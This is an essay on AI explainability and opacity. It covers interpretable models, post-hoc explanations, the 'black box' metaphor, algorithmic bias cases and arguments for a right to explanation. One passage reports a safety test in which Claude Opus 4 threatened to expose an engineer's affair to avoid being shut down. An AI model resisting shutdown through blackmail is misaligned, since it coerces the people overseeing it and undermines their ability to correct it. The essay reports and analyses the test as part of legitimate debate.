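# Must AI systems be explainable? Interpretability requirements and the politics of opacity

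## What it means for an AI system to be opaque, interpretable or explained

The explainability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which people can find out how it works and why it gave a particular output. Explainability grew into a research field after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, called for work on systems that people could understand and trust. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or a benefit, and European law requires explanations of some of those decisions. Yet Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that neither of the two main European statutes, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, defines "explanation".

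The demand for explanations is a response to opacity. A system is opaque to a person or group who cannot find out or cannot understand how it works. An explanation requirement is a moral or legal demand that someone explain a system, or a decision made with it, to someone else. The explainer is usually the decision-maker, the organisation that builds or uses the system to decide about people. A person the organisation decides about is a decision-subject.

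### Models, training and weights

Suppose a lender has records of several thousand past borrowers, showing their incomes, jobs, addresses, earlier defaults (failures to repay) and whether each one repaid the loan. Its analysts use these records to draw up a rule that approves applicants only if they earn at least 30,000 and have not defaulted in the past two years. This rule is a model, a procedure that turns facts about a case (the inputs) into a prediction or recommendation (the output). Anyone can apply it by hand. An applicant who earns 34,000 and defaulted fourteen months ago fails the second condition, but will pass in ten months if their income stays at or above 30,000. An applicant who has never defaulted but earns 28,000 fails the first condition by 2,000.

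The lender could instead use machine learning, in which a computer works the model out from the records. In a very simple version, which Tajouri and colleagues use as an illustration, the computer multiplies income by −0.2, credit history by −0.3 and the number of recent defaults by 0.5, then adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the lender refuses the loan. The multipliers are the model's weights, and training adjusts them, usually in many small steps, until the outputs fit the records. With three weights, a reader can still see that income counts in an applicant's favour and defaults count against them.

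A neural network consists of many such sums arranged in layers. Each layer's results pass through another mathematical function and become inputs to the next layer. Suppose the lender trains a network with a hundred thousand weights on the same records. The network gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above some cutoff. The engineers choose the layout, the training procedure and the data. As the philosopher Zednik (2019) stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not choose the final values of the weights, so they only partly determine how the network solves the problem.

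Anyone with access to a network's weights can print them out, but the weights interact, so no single weight shows how much an applicant's income counts. The effect of an extra thousand in income may depend on the job, the address and everything else on the form. Zednik adds that networks often form patterns spread across many weights, which someone reading the weights one at a time would miss. The training process is no easier to follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) observes that researchers with full access to the process still do not understand it, so lack of access cannot be the only problem.

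### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations, faithfulness and disclosure

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its own decision rule. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict test, which a model passes if a person could take the inputs and the weights and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan rule passes easily. Lipton also argues that the type of model does not settle whether it is interpretable. A rule list with thousands of entries may be harder to follow than a small neural network, although people tend to count rules and weighted sums as interpretable and neural networks as not. A weight can also be readable without being informative. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune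 system.

Whether a system is interpretable also depends on who is trying to understand it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts logistic regression, a weighted-sum method, as interpretable. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose the method partly because it is interpretable. But Górski means interpretable to people who know some machine learning, and most loan applicants do not.

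For the neural network, the lender has to apply a separate method afterwards to produce an explanation of the output, called a post-hoc explanation. One popular method, SHAP, starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the applicant's score among the inputs. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. The average is 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives exactly the applicant's score of 0.8, and the lender refuses the application. The network did not calculate the score by adding these figures.

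Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the network's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The lender reads this weighted sum rather than the network itself, and it holds at best for applicants much like this one. Counterfactual explanations give a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. In Górski's example, a 55-year-old applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan for someone aged 50 or younger.

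Any of these accounts may be wrong about the network. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the lender trains a second program on letters by human loan officers and uses it to write a reason for each of the network's refusals. One applicant's letter blames a recent default, which sounds right because a loan officer would have written the same thing. If the network's score actually depended on the applicant's address, the letter is plausible but unfaithful, a combination that Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst case where there are legal consequences. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, since explanations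 simplify and so lose information, and they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. There is no settled way to measure faithfulness. The available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results for the same explanation, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Disclosure means providing information about a system, such as its purpose, data or error rates, whether or not anyone understands its inner workings.

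These four notions come apart on the loan example:

- The lender uses the two-condition rule, tells nobody what it is and sends out bare refusals. The model is interpretable, but there is no disclosure and no explanation of any kind.
- The lender uses the network and publishes its purpose, a description of the training records and the share of good borrowers it wrongly refuses. That is disclosure, and useful disclosure, about a model that nobody can follow.
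- The lender uses the network, publishes nothing, and sends the refused applicant the made-up letter about a default. This is a post-hoc explanation without faithfulness, and it discloses nothing true.
- An engineer at the lender works out, correctly, that a blank income field caused one refusal by the network, and keeps quiet about it. The explanation is faithful, with no interpretable model and no disclosure.

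Faithfulness is a property of an explanation, so it requires one, but the explanation need not be post-hoc. A clerk can explain a decision by reading the failed condition directly from the rule, with no extra method. That explanation is faithful unless the clerk misreads the rule, which can happen however interpretable the rule is.

Usage of these terms varies in the literature. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and Lipton uses "transparency" to mean roughly the property that makes a model interpretable.

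### Where opacity comes from, and for whom

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources, and writers on the subject still rely on her list. The first is secrecy by companies or states. The second is lack of technical training, because reading code is a specialist skill. The third is scale, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) paraphrases as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the kind of reasoning that humans can manage.

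The point of the list is practical, because what cures one source may do nothing for another. Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016), in *The Tyranny of Data?*, go through the remedies. Against secrecy they suggest legislation that pushes decision-makers towards open systems, while granting that companies and governments have strong interests on the other side. If the lender is hiding its two-condition rule, a court order would end the opacity in an afternoon, with no research required. Where people lack training, Lepri and colleagues propose better education and independent experts who can advise those affected. That would help an applicant who has the lender's logistic regression formula in hand and can make nothing of it. For scale they recommend replacing the model with an interpretable one, possibly at some cost in accuracy. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate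 of interpretable models.)

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* instead groups lack of training and scale together, as problems that explanation tools can deal with, so the lender could keep the network and add a tool such as SHAP. The two works therefore disagree about how to treat the third source, and much depends on how faithful the added explanations are. Both works agree that secrecy is a separate problem. An explanation tool that the lender runs privately doesn't help the applicant. *The What, the Why, and the How* also allows that ending secrecy may not always be desirable. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, give two of the usual reasons, trade secrets and the danger that people will abuse what they learn.

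Opacity is deliberate when someone chooses to withhold information, and technical when the model is too complex for even experts with full access to follow. A single system can have both. If a regulator makes the lender publish all hundred thousand weights of a secret network, that removes the deliberate opacity but not the technical opacity. Giving experts more training would not remove the technical opacity either. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people who are competent to understand a system in principle may fail in practice because there are too many weights to go through. A lender that picks the network when the rule would have served just as well falls between the two categories, because it has chosen technical opacity without withholding anything.

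Burrell's list of three sources may not be complete for every purpose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends her approach from algorithms to AI governance and identifies six forms of opacity, including the kind that arises when standards bodies translate broad norms into technical rules. Her three sources still explain much of the opacity between a single system and the people around it.

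The second source already implies that a system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Zednik starts from this point and borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of it that are relevant to explaining what it does. For Zednik, which elements are relevant depends on the person's job. When a bank uses an automated risk assessor, the teller needs to know in what format to enter a date of birth, and the back-office employee who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant needs to know the factors behind a refusal, and an examiner from a regulator needs to find out whether the system has come to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Only the engineers need to know what happens between input and output, so a network can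 be clear enough for the teller and still thoroughly opaque to the engineer who built it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) remarks that such systems are often opaque to the people they affect and, where machine learning is involved, typically to experts too, so an applicant who hires an expert may still not get an explanation.

### How it works, why this decision, and whether it was justified

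Someone who asks a lender to "explain" a refusal could want an account of how the model works, the reason for this particular decision, or an argument that the decision was right.

Global and local explanations are easy to confuse because the same methods serve both. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single output. If the lender averages the size of the SHAP figures over all its applicants, it may find that defaults generally matter most, followed by income and then employment. This global finding does not tell a particular applicant why they were refused. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall, but one person was refused mainly because of their credit history. The difference hardly matters for the two-condition rule, since anyone who knows the rule and the applicant's file can work out the reason for the decision.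 Knowing the network's general tendencies is not enough to do that.

Whether the decision was justified is a separate question. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. In the case of Górski's 55-year-old, "We refused you because of your age" may be a faithful explanation, but it is a poor justification, and it may be useful to the applicant mainly as evidence in a discrimination complaint. Everyone can see from the interpretable rule that the lender draws the line at 30,000, but an applicant on 29,900 with no debts cannot learn from it why the line should be there. That answer would have to come from outside the model, from repayment data, lending law and the amount of loss the lender is prepared to bear.

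Górski concludes that the law should give borrowers a justification as well as a technical explanation. Górski compares this with court cases, where the parties expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a record of the neurons that fired during deliberation. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that decision-subjects want to know both how an outcome arose and why it is right, and that the usual technical methods address only how it arose.

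A justification may still need an explanation, however. Suppose the lender defends a refusal by showing that people with recent defaults often fail to repay. That is a respectable reason, but if the network's score came from the applicant's address, it was not the reason for this refusal. The comparison with judges has the same problem, since a judge can also write a sound opinion for a result reached on other grounds. Kolářová and Schmude address this by asking for both a statement of the goals and norms behind the decision and a descriptive record that shows whether the decision-maker kept to them. The record also matters to the applicant because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes, nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never written down.

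## How well the name "black box" fits AI

People who call an AI system a black box may mean that nobody can understand it (technical opacity) or that its owner will not say how it works (deliberate opacity). The phrase had a different meaning when engineers first used it.

### From sealed equipment to secret algorithms

The phrase became popular during the Second World War at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, where engineers housed radar components such as amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. To use a component, an engineer only had to know what output signal a given input would produce. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, later turned this into a general method. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Black Box Method* describes an engineer who experiments on sealed equipment to deduce what it does or how it could be wired. A linguist without usable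 knowledge of brain tissue is in a similar position.

Experiments of this kind cannot show what is inside the box. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that indefinitely many different circuits can behave the same from the outside. Similarly, someone who sent the lender thousands of made-up applications might learn to predict its refusals without knowing whether a written rule or a network was producing them.

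Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, defined a black box in 1961 as a device that performs a definite operation, whether or not we know anything about the structure that performs it. Two years later the philosopher Mario Bunge published a formal theory of black boxes. For Bunge, the contents of the box are "altogether irrelevant to the approach under consideration", which deals only with what goes in and what comes out. Treating a system as a black box is therefore a way of studying it, and the inside need not be secret or hard to understand. A researcher could treat even the lender's two-condition rule as a black box by looking only at applications and refusals.

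Later the phrase also came to describe systems that the people studying them could not understand. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, denied that programs were black boxes, since people design programs and can open them up and look inside. But when the computer scientists Klaus Haefner and Joseph Weizenbaum debated AI in the magazine *Der Spiegel*, long before today's language models, the moderator remarked that complex programs were often impenetrable even to their own programmers. In the exchange, which Eurozine quotes, the moderator added that people then "fall back on" the black box model, which Bunge had used by choice.

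Neural networks complicate Newell and Simon's point. In *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*, Sudmann quotes Roland Memisevic, the chief scientist of an AI company, who says that engineers can record and measure every detail of an artificial network, which nobody can do with a brain. An engineer can look inside the network, as Newell and Simon said, and still learn little, because so many neurons interact. By the older definitions, a network with published weights is hardly a black box.

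The sociologist Bruno Latour used "blackboxing" differently, to describe how technology becomes more obscure as it succeeds. When a machine runs well, he wrote in 1999, people pay attention only to its inputs and outputs. If the lender's clerks stop asking how the approval rule works because it has never caused trouble, they have blackboxed it, even if they could read the rule on the office wall.

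The legal scholar Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, did most to attach the phrase to secrecy. Pasquale plays on two of its meanings, the recorder in an aircraft and the system whose workings are mysterious, because companies record people closely while hiding what they do with the records. They keep their boxes closed in three ways:

- Real secrecy puts a barrier around information, as a password does.
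- Legal secrecy obliges people who know something to keep it to themselves.
- Obfuscation hides information that has to come out, for instance by answering a request with 30 million pages of documents.

Pasquale calls the result opacity and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility", which excludes anything that nobody could make comprehensible. At technology companies, Pasquale thought, complexity mattered less than secrecy, since Google's search engineers could at least work on their own copies of the web. This 2015 judgement concerned search rankings and social media feeds, and it does not carry over easily to large language models, which even their own engineers struggle to explain. Pasquale also noted that secrecy and complexity can reinforce each other. Financiers have responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated, and in such cases Pasquale wants regulators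 to limit the complexity itself.

The two meanings of "black box" can make a bad argument look valid. For example, someone might argue that a vendor's system is a black box because the vendor keeps it secret, that nobody can understand a black box, and that nobody can therefore expect the vendor to explain the system. The conclusion does not follow, because "black box" means deliberate opacity in the first premise and technical opacity in the second. Some official wording allows the same confusion. The UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute call an AI system a black box if its operation and reasoning are "opaque or inaccessible to human understanding", which a reader could apply to a secret rule as easily as to a neural network.

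That definition appears in a report for Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, by Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020). Their example of non-technical opacity is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to build an AI lie detector for border checks. When Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's ethics report, the authorities refused, saying it was commercial information. An ethics report is written in ordinary prose, so complexity could not have been the obstacle. The EU's General Court partly overturned the refusal in 2021.

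### Whether "AI" now means what nobody can explain

The legal definitions of AI do not mention opacity. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses almost the same words. The Act's preamble includes systems that learn from data and systems that reason from hand-coded knowledge, which people can often read. It excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as the lender's two-condition rule. The model with three weights is harder to classify. A computer learned it from the records, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some simple methods even though they can infer. The official definition therefore excludes some of the easiest systems to understand,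 but because they are simple rather than because people can understand them.

Some scholars go further than the law. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) traces an "opacity deficit" to the black box nature of advanced AI systems and treats it as an inherent obstacle to their legitimacy. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) suggests that opacity might be unavoidable because machine learning finds patterns across more variables than people can picture at once. On this account, opacity is a condition of getting results that people could not reach alone. That may be true of large networks, but it can't be true of machine learning in general, since the model with three weights is also machine learning and anyone can read it.

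People also have an older habit, known as the "AI effect", of no longer calling a system AI once it works and they are used to it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people regard a system as "just computation" once they understand it. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that it had relied on brute force. If people always reacted like this, "AI" would mean whatever part of computing nobody had explained yet, and "explainable AI" would be close to a contradiction.

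However, the history does not neatly fit this. Software that reads printed text also stopped counting as AI, but mainly because it became reliable and ordinary. Most of its users do not know how it works. According to Foryciarz and colleagues, companies have in recent years extended the name AI to decades-old statistical methods such as logistic regression and decision trees, and even to the recommendation features in Microsoft PowerPoint.

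Foryciarz and colleagues think this relabelling has a cost. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Vendors and journalists call simple statistical models "AI".
2. The public has learned that AI is a black box that nobody can understand.
3. People therefore assume that the simple models are beyond understanding too.
4. So the designers of simple models escape demands for transparency that they could easily meet.

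Foryciarz and colleagues note that many of the systems that became notorious for bias used readable methods, not neural networks, and this is hard to dispute. Their conclusion that people use the mystique of AI as an excuse needs more support. The iBorderCtrl case does not show anyone doing so, because officials justified secrecy around a product sold as AI by citing commercial confidentiality and never claimed that the system was too complex to explain.

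One response is to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directed the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, announced that the centre would no longer use that term or "machine learning". Its staff would instead describe each technology as specifically as they could, say where corporate or government secrecy kept them from understanding it, name the companies responsible, and attribute actions to people and never to the technology. The policy is awkward when discussing a law called the AI Act, but a specific description can reveal what the general term hides. "A hospital uses AI to find patients who need extra care" sounds harmless, but "a hospital ranks patients by a prediction of how much money they will cost next year, and offers extra care to those at the top" raises the question of whether cost is a good measure of need.

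### A fault that was visible from outside

The second sentence describes a real commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

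The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, and compared the health of patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same help. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had ranked equally, the Black share of automatically selected patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

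The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted medical costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But its designers had used cost as a stand-in for need, and Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined cost with health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

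The researchers could discover this without reading the model's weights because they knew what the algorithm predicted, what scores it gave and how sick the patients were. An interpretable model might not have helped. A reader could have followed every step of a rule that raised scores for high past spending and found it sensible, and a faithful post-hoc explanation would have reported the same rule. A post published by the LSE Media Policy Project (2016) had already argued that even when people cannot understand an algorithm, they can inspect the data that go into it, restrict where organisations use it, and demand outputs that do not fall unequally on different groups.

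Foryciarz and colleagues describe a fictional data scientist, Jasmine, who has to help a hospital choose 50 patients out of more than 1,200 for a support programme. Before building a model, she asks the managers and doctors what they mean by a "needy" patient, whether they would rather miss sick patients or include healthy ones, and what data she may use. Their answers will shape the model whatever method she picks, and the hospital could publish them in plain language.

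A model's internal workings can still matter. The hospital algorithm's fault lay in a target that people had chosen and could state in a few words. But if the lender's network has learned to lower scores for certain addresses, that pattern won't appear in any design document, because no designer chose it. Comparing outcomes might reveal it, though only if someone thinks to compare applicants by address.

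Longo and Kudina take the argument against opening the box further than the hospital case allows. They find two hidden premises in talk of black boxes. One is that whatever matters politically about an algorithm lies inside it, in its code, weights or training data. The other is that the algorithm is a self-contained thing that acts on people from outside. Together, these premises imply that people who cannot see inside an algorithm cannot engage with its politics. They reject both premises and call it a category mistake to confuse how a system works with what is at stake in it. They note that gig workers have developed tactics for gaming Uber's surge pricing without seeing its code.

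The hospital case supports half of this. The issue was who got care, and reading the weights would not have settled whether the result was fair. But unlike the drivers, the patients could not have worked out the problem from their own experience. Each patient knew at most about their own treatment, and the disparity appeared only when researchers combined the records of nearly 50,000 people. The public had no access to those records, so deliberate opacity was still an obstacle.

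### Enchanted determinism

Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue in *Enchanted Determinism* that the way people talk about deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) protects its makers. They begin with the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people had given up magic for the belief that they could, in principle, master all things by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet its experts describe it in terms of magic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "still a kind of magic", and others in the field have compared it to alchemy.

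Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Deep learning systems make accurate predictions, at least by the measures their makers have chosen.
2. Nobody can fully explain why the predictions are so accurate.
3. Experts, journalists and companies therefore describe the systems as magical or superhuman.
4. People who accept this description trust the predictions and stop asking for the reasons behind them.
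5. Organisations use the systems to sort people, for example in lending and policing, and the sorting shapes those people's lives.
6. When the sorting does harm, the makers can say that nobody could have known.
7. The makers therefore gain power over people without responsibility for the results.

In Campolo and Crawford's phrase "enchanted determinism," "enchanted" refers to the mystery and "determinism" to the confident sorting. They insist that this is more than marketing. They are interested in systems that succeed, and they find that the field's critics use the same language as its salespeople.

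AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, illustrates the third step. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. A reporter for *Wired* called the move beautiful and AI's talents "rather mysterious", and Lee said the program's play had left him speechless. Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo was carrying out mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human play. That is correct but does not explain why the move was good.

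Their other main case is closer to the harm they have in mind. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tried to predict sexual orientation from dating website photographs, using only white faces. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, which a logistic regression used to classify it. The system was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges recruited online. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and said their results were consistent with a theory about hormones before birth.

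Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures have replaced an explanation. The study contains no evidence of a biological mechanism, and outperforming a group of online workers is weak evidence of what people in general can perceive. People choose their own dating photographs, so the model could simply have learned from grooming, pose and lighting as well as the shape of a face, and a high score does not show which of these it used. Someone who already believed the model could detect what humans cannot might easily miss this possibility.

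The later steps of the argument are weaker. Mystery doesn't always produce trust. Sudmann quotes the MIT computer scientist Tommi Jaakkola, who warns against relying on a "black box" method for investment, medical or military decisions. Someone who hears that nobody understands a system may well decide not to use it in hospitals. In the sixth step, Campolo and Crawford supply the plea of "how could we have known?" themselves, and neither AlphaGo nor the face study shows a developer using it to escape liability. They explain how such an excuse could work but don't establish how often anyone has used it.

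### The "black box myth" and what developers do know

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, brings a similar charge against the makers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The occasion was a safety test by the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails which revealed that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 84% of runs the model threatened to expose the affair. News coverage of the test described AI's inner workings as a black box. Salvaggio's argument against this kind of coverage has five premises:

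1. Engineers know how a language model works. It links words by their positions in a vast mathematical space, and it responds to a prompt with text that suits the prompt.
2. What remains opaque is how training produced the particular links in the weights.
3. Companies and journalists talk as if the black box concealed a mind making moral choices.
4. This impression helps to sell the models, and it draws attention away from people whom AI already affects and towards imagined future dangers.
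5. The training data, the hidden instructions to the model (the "system prompt") and the rules for filtering its text are not mysterious at all. Companies know them and choose not to share them.

Salvaggio concludes that the public should demand transparency about those choices without waiting for researchers to make the models interpretable. On this view, the blackmail was just a fitting continuation of a lurid story, since the researchers had left the model to choose between blackmail and shutdown.

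AI researchers usually accept much of this but dispute how far the first premise applies. Developers know a model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together. They also know what text they trained it on and what they trained it to do, which is first to predict the next piece of text and then to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. But they do not know most of what the resulting weights compute. Salvaggio concedes that the weights are opaque and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was accurate when he wrote that people do not understand how their own AI creations work.

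Salvaggio doesn't acknowledge how much this concession weakens the essay's argument. Knowing that they trained their network to predict repayment doesn't tell the lender's engineers whether it relies on addresses. Similarly, "the model produces text that suits the prompt" is true whether the model blackmails the engineer or accepts the shutdown, so it cannot explain why one happened more often than the other. Salvaggio also states flatly that the model is not capable of moral reasoning. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of word prediction. If nobody knows most of what the weights compute, nobody can rule out moral reasoning by examining them.

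Salvaggio also claims that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in the model's text. This is partly true. Training to predict text pushes a model towards common continuations, even in tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same.

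However, the claim fails as a general rule. A model predicts what comes next given everything in the prompt, and most long prompts have never occurred before, so there is no record of what usually follows them. How the model goes beyond its data in such cases depends on its weights, which nobody can read. Developers also train models further after the prediction stage, which can change their output drastically. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded a model already trained on text for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, although correct answers had not become any more common in the original data. AlphaGo, a much simpler kind of system, had shown something similar with its famous 37th move, which it calculated a human player would choose about once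 in ten thousand such games.

The blackmail test itself counts against the claim. Salvaggio argues that the leading companies train on much the same data and that the same data lead to the same outcomes. Days after the essay appeared, Anthropic published results from a similar scenario for sixteen models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers altered the scenario. If the prompt and the shared training data had determined the result, the two models should have behaved alike. The difference came from something in how the companies had built or trained them, which Salvaggio does not identify.

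The fifth premise does not depend on any of this. Salvaggio's best example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Salvaggio writes that much of its distinctive character came from a line in its system prompt that told it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Anyone who read English could understand that line, but users could not normally see it. In May 2025, after Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, its maker, xAI, started publishing the system prompts. Publishing them required a decision by the company but no advance in research, and it made Grok's weights no easier to understand.

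## Whether people are owed an explanation

xAI could publish Grok's system prompts whenever it chose, but that does not show that it owed them to anyone. A person has a moral claim to an explanation only if their interest in getting one is strong enough to justify the trouble it causes the decision-maker. Philosophers and lawyers have defended such a claim on several grounds, from the need to correct mistakes to the respect that institutions owe people. Critics reply that if a system has proved itself in tests, people may use it whether or not anyone can explain it.

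### Looking after one's own interests

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify its weakest teachers, and took the results into account when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were secret, so teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an answer:

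1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, to plan around the rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness put right.
2. This interest is especially weighty when an institution has power over people who cannot reasonably avoid it.
3. Opaque decisions threaten the interest, whether computers or officials make them.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
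5. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
6. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The second premise covers courts, welfare offices, and private firms that control goods people need. A lender would qualify in a society where people need credit to study or buy a home.

Vredenburgh asks fairly little of decision-makers. They should tell people the relevant rule, the main reasons for it, and what generally brings about the result it rewards. The lender might say that it refuses anyone with a default in the past two years because such borrowers often default again, and that people who reduce their debts before borrowing usually keep up their repayments. Neither statement describes what happened inside the model when it scored a particular applicant.

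A critic of the fourth premise could point to Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. The employers used personality tests, and all of them rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint with one piece of evidence and no explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that a poor credit score cost them a job probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. This is a fair point, but Behm's father contributed legal knowledge, so the case supports giving people expert help at least as strongly as it supports giving them explanations. Vredenburgh asks for both.

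The fifth premise faces a dilemma, because an explanation simple enough for most people to follow may leave out what they need to know, while tailoring a detailed one to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the rules in general terms and providing free experts to help people apply them, much as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

People can sometimes contest a decision knowing only in general terms how the system works. The Australian government used an algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers had rightly claimed benefits for fortnights in which they earned little or nothing, but the algorithm counted them as earning all year and sent them debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without learning anything more about how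 the government had handled their own case.

That worked because one sentence could describe the whole fault. For a network with a hundred thousand weights, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates it and using the simpler model's rules to explain its decisions. She calls such explanations "both possible and cheap", which is optimistic. If the simpler model is unfaithful and wrongly blames an applicant's debts, the applicant could spend a year paying them off and then be refused again.

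Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may resist accurate explanation. When a high-stakes decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, the right prohibits opaque procedures that give them no chance to learn how to satisfy the rules. The lender may then have to give up the network, which would be a much greater burden than writing letters.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, attack the fourth premise. They argue that in most cases an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or less effective than some alternative at giving people what they want from it. They grant that occasionally only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. Rarity alone doesn't rule out a right, however. Most defendants never win an appeal, but few people think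 this makes the right to appeal pointless, since nobody knows in advance whose conviction is unsafe. This comparison helps Vredenburgh only if explanations do expose bad decisions when they occur.

### Contesting mistakes

A narrower argument concentrates on errors:

1. Every way of making decisions produces some mistakes.
2. People should be able to challenge mistakes that harm them.
3. To challenge the reasoning behind a decision, they have to know what the reasoning was.
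4. Decision-makers therefore owe them an explanation of it.

The argument doesn't apply to the many mistakes that lie in the data. If the lender's file records a default that never happened, the applicant needs only to see the file. But suppose the file correctly shows that an applicant earned nothing for eight months while caring for a baby, and the network treats this like any other spell of unemployment. The applicant's complaint is then about how the network interpreted the facts. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sees no good alternative to explanation for such complaints.

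The lender has at least a partial alternative, which is to have a loan officer decide the case again without the network and give reasons for the new decision. This would help the applicant without anyone finding out what the network had done, but it would leave the fault in place for everyone who didn't appeal.

Explanations could help developers find and repair such faults, although developers can sometimes manage without them. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, for example, the reason was easy to guess. Buijsman points out that subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. Even when the diagnosis is correct, changing one part of a network to repair the fault can have unintended effects elsewhere.

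### Respect and public reason

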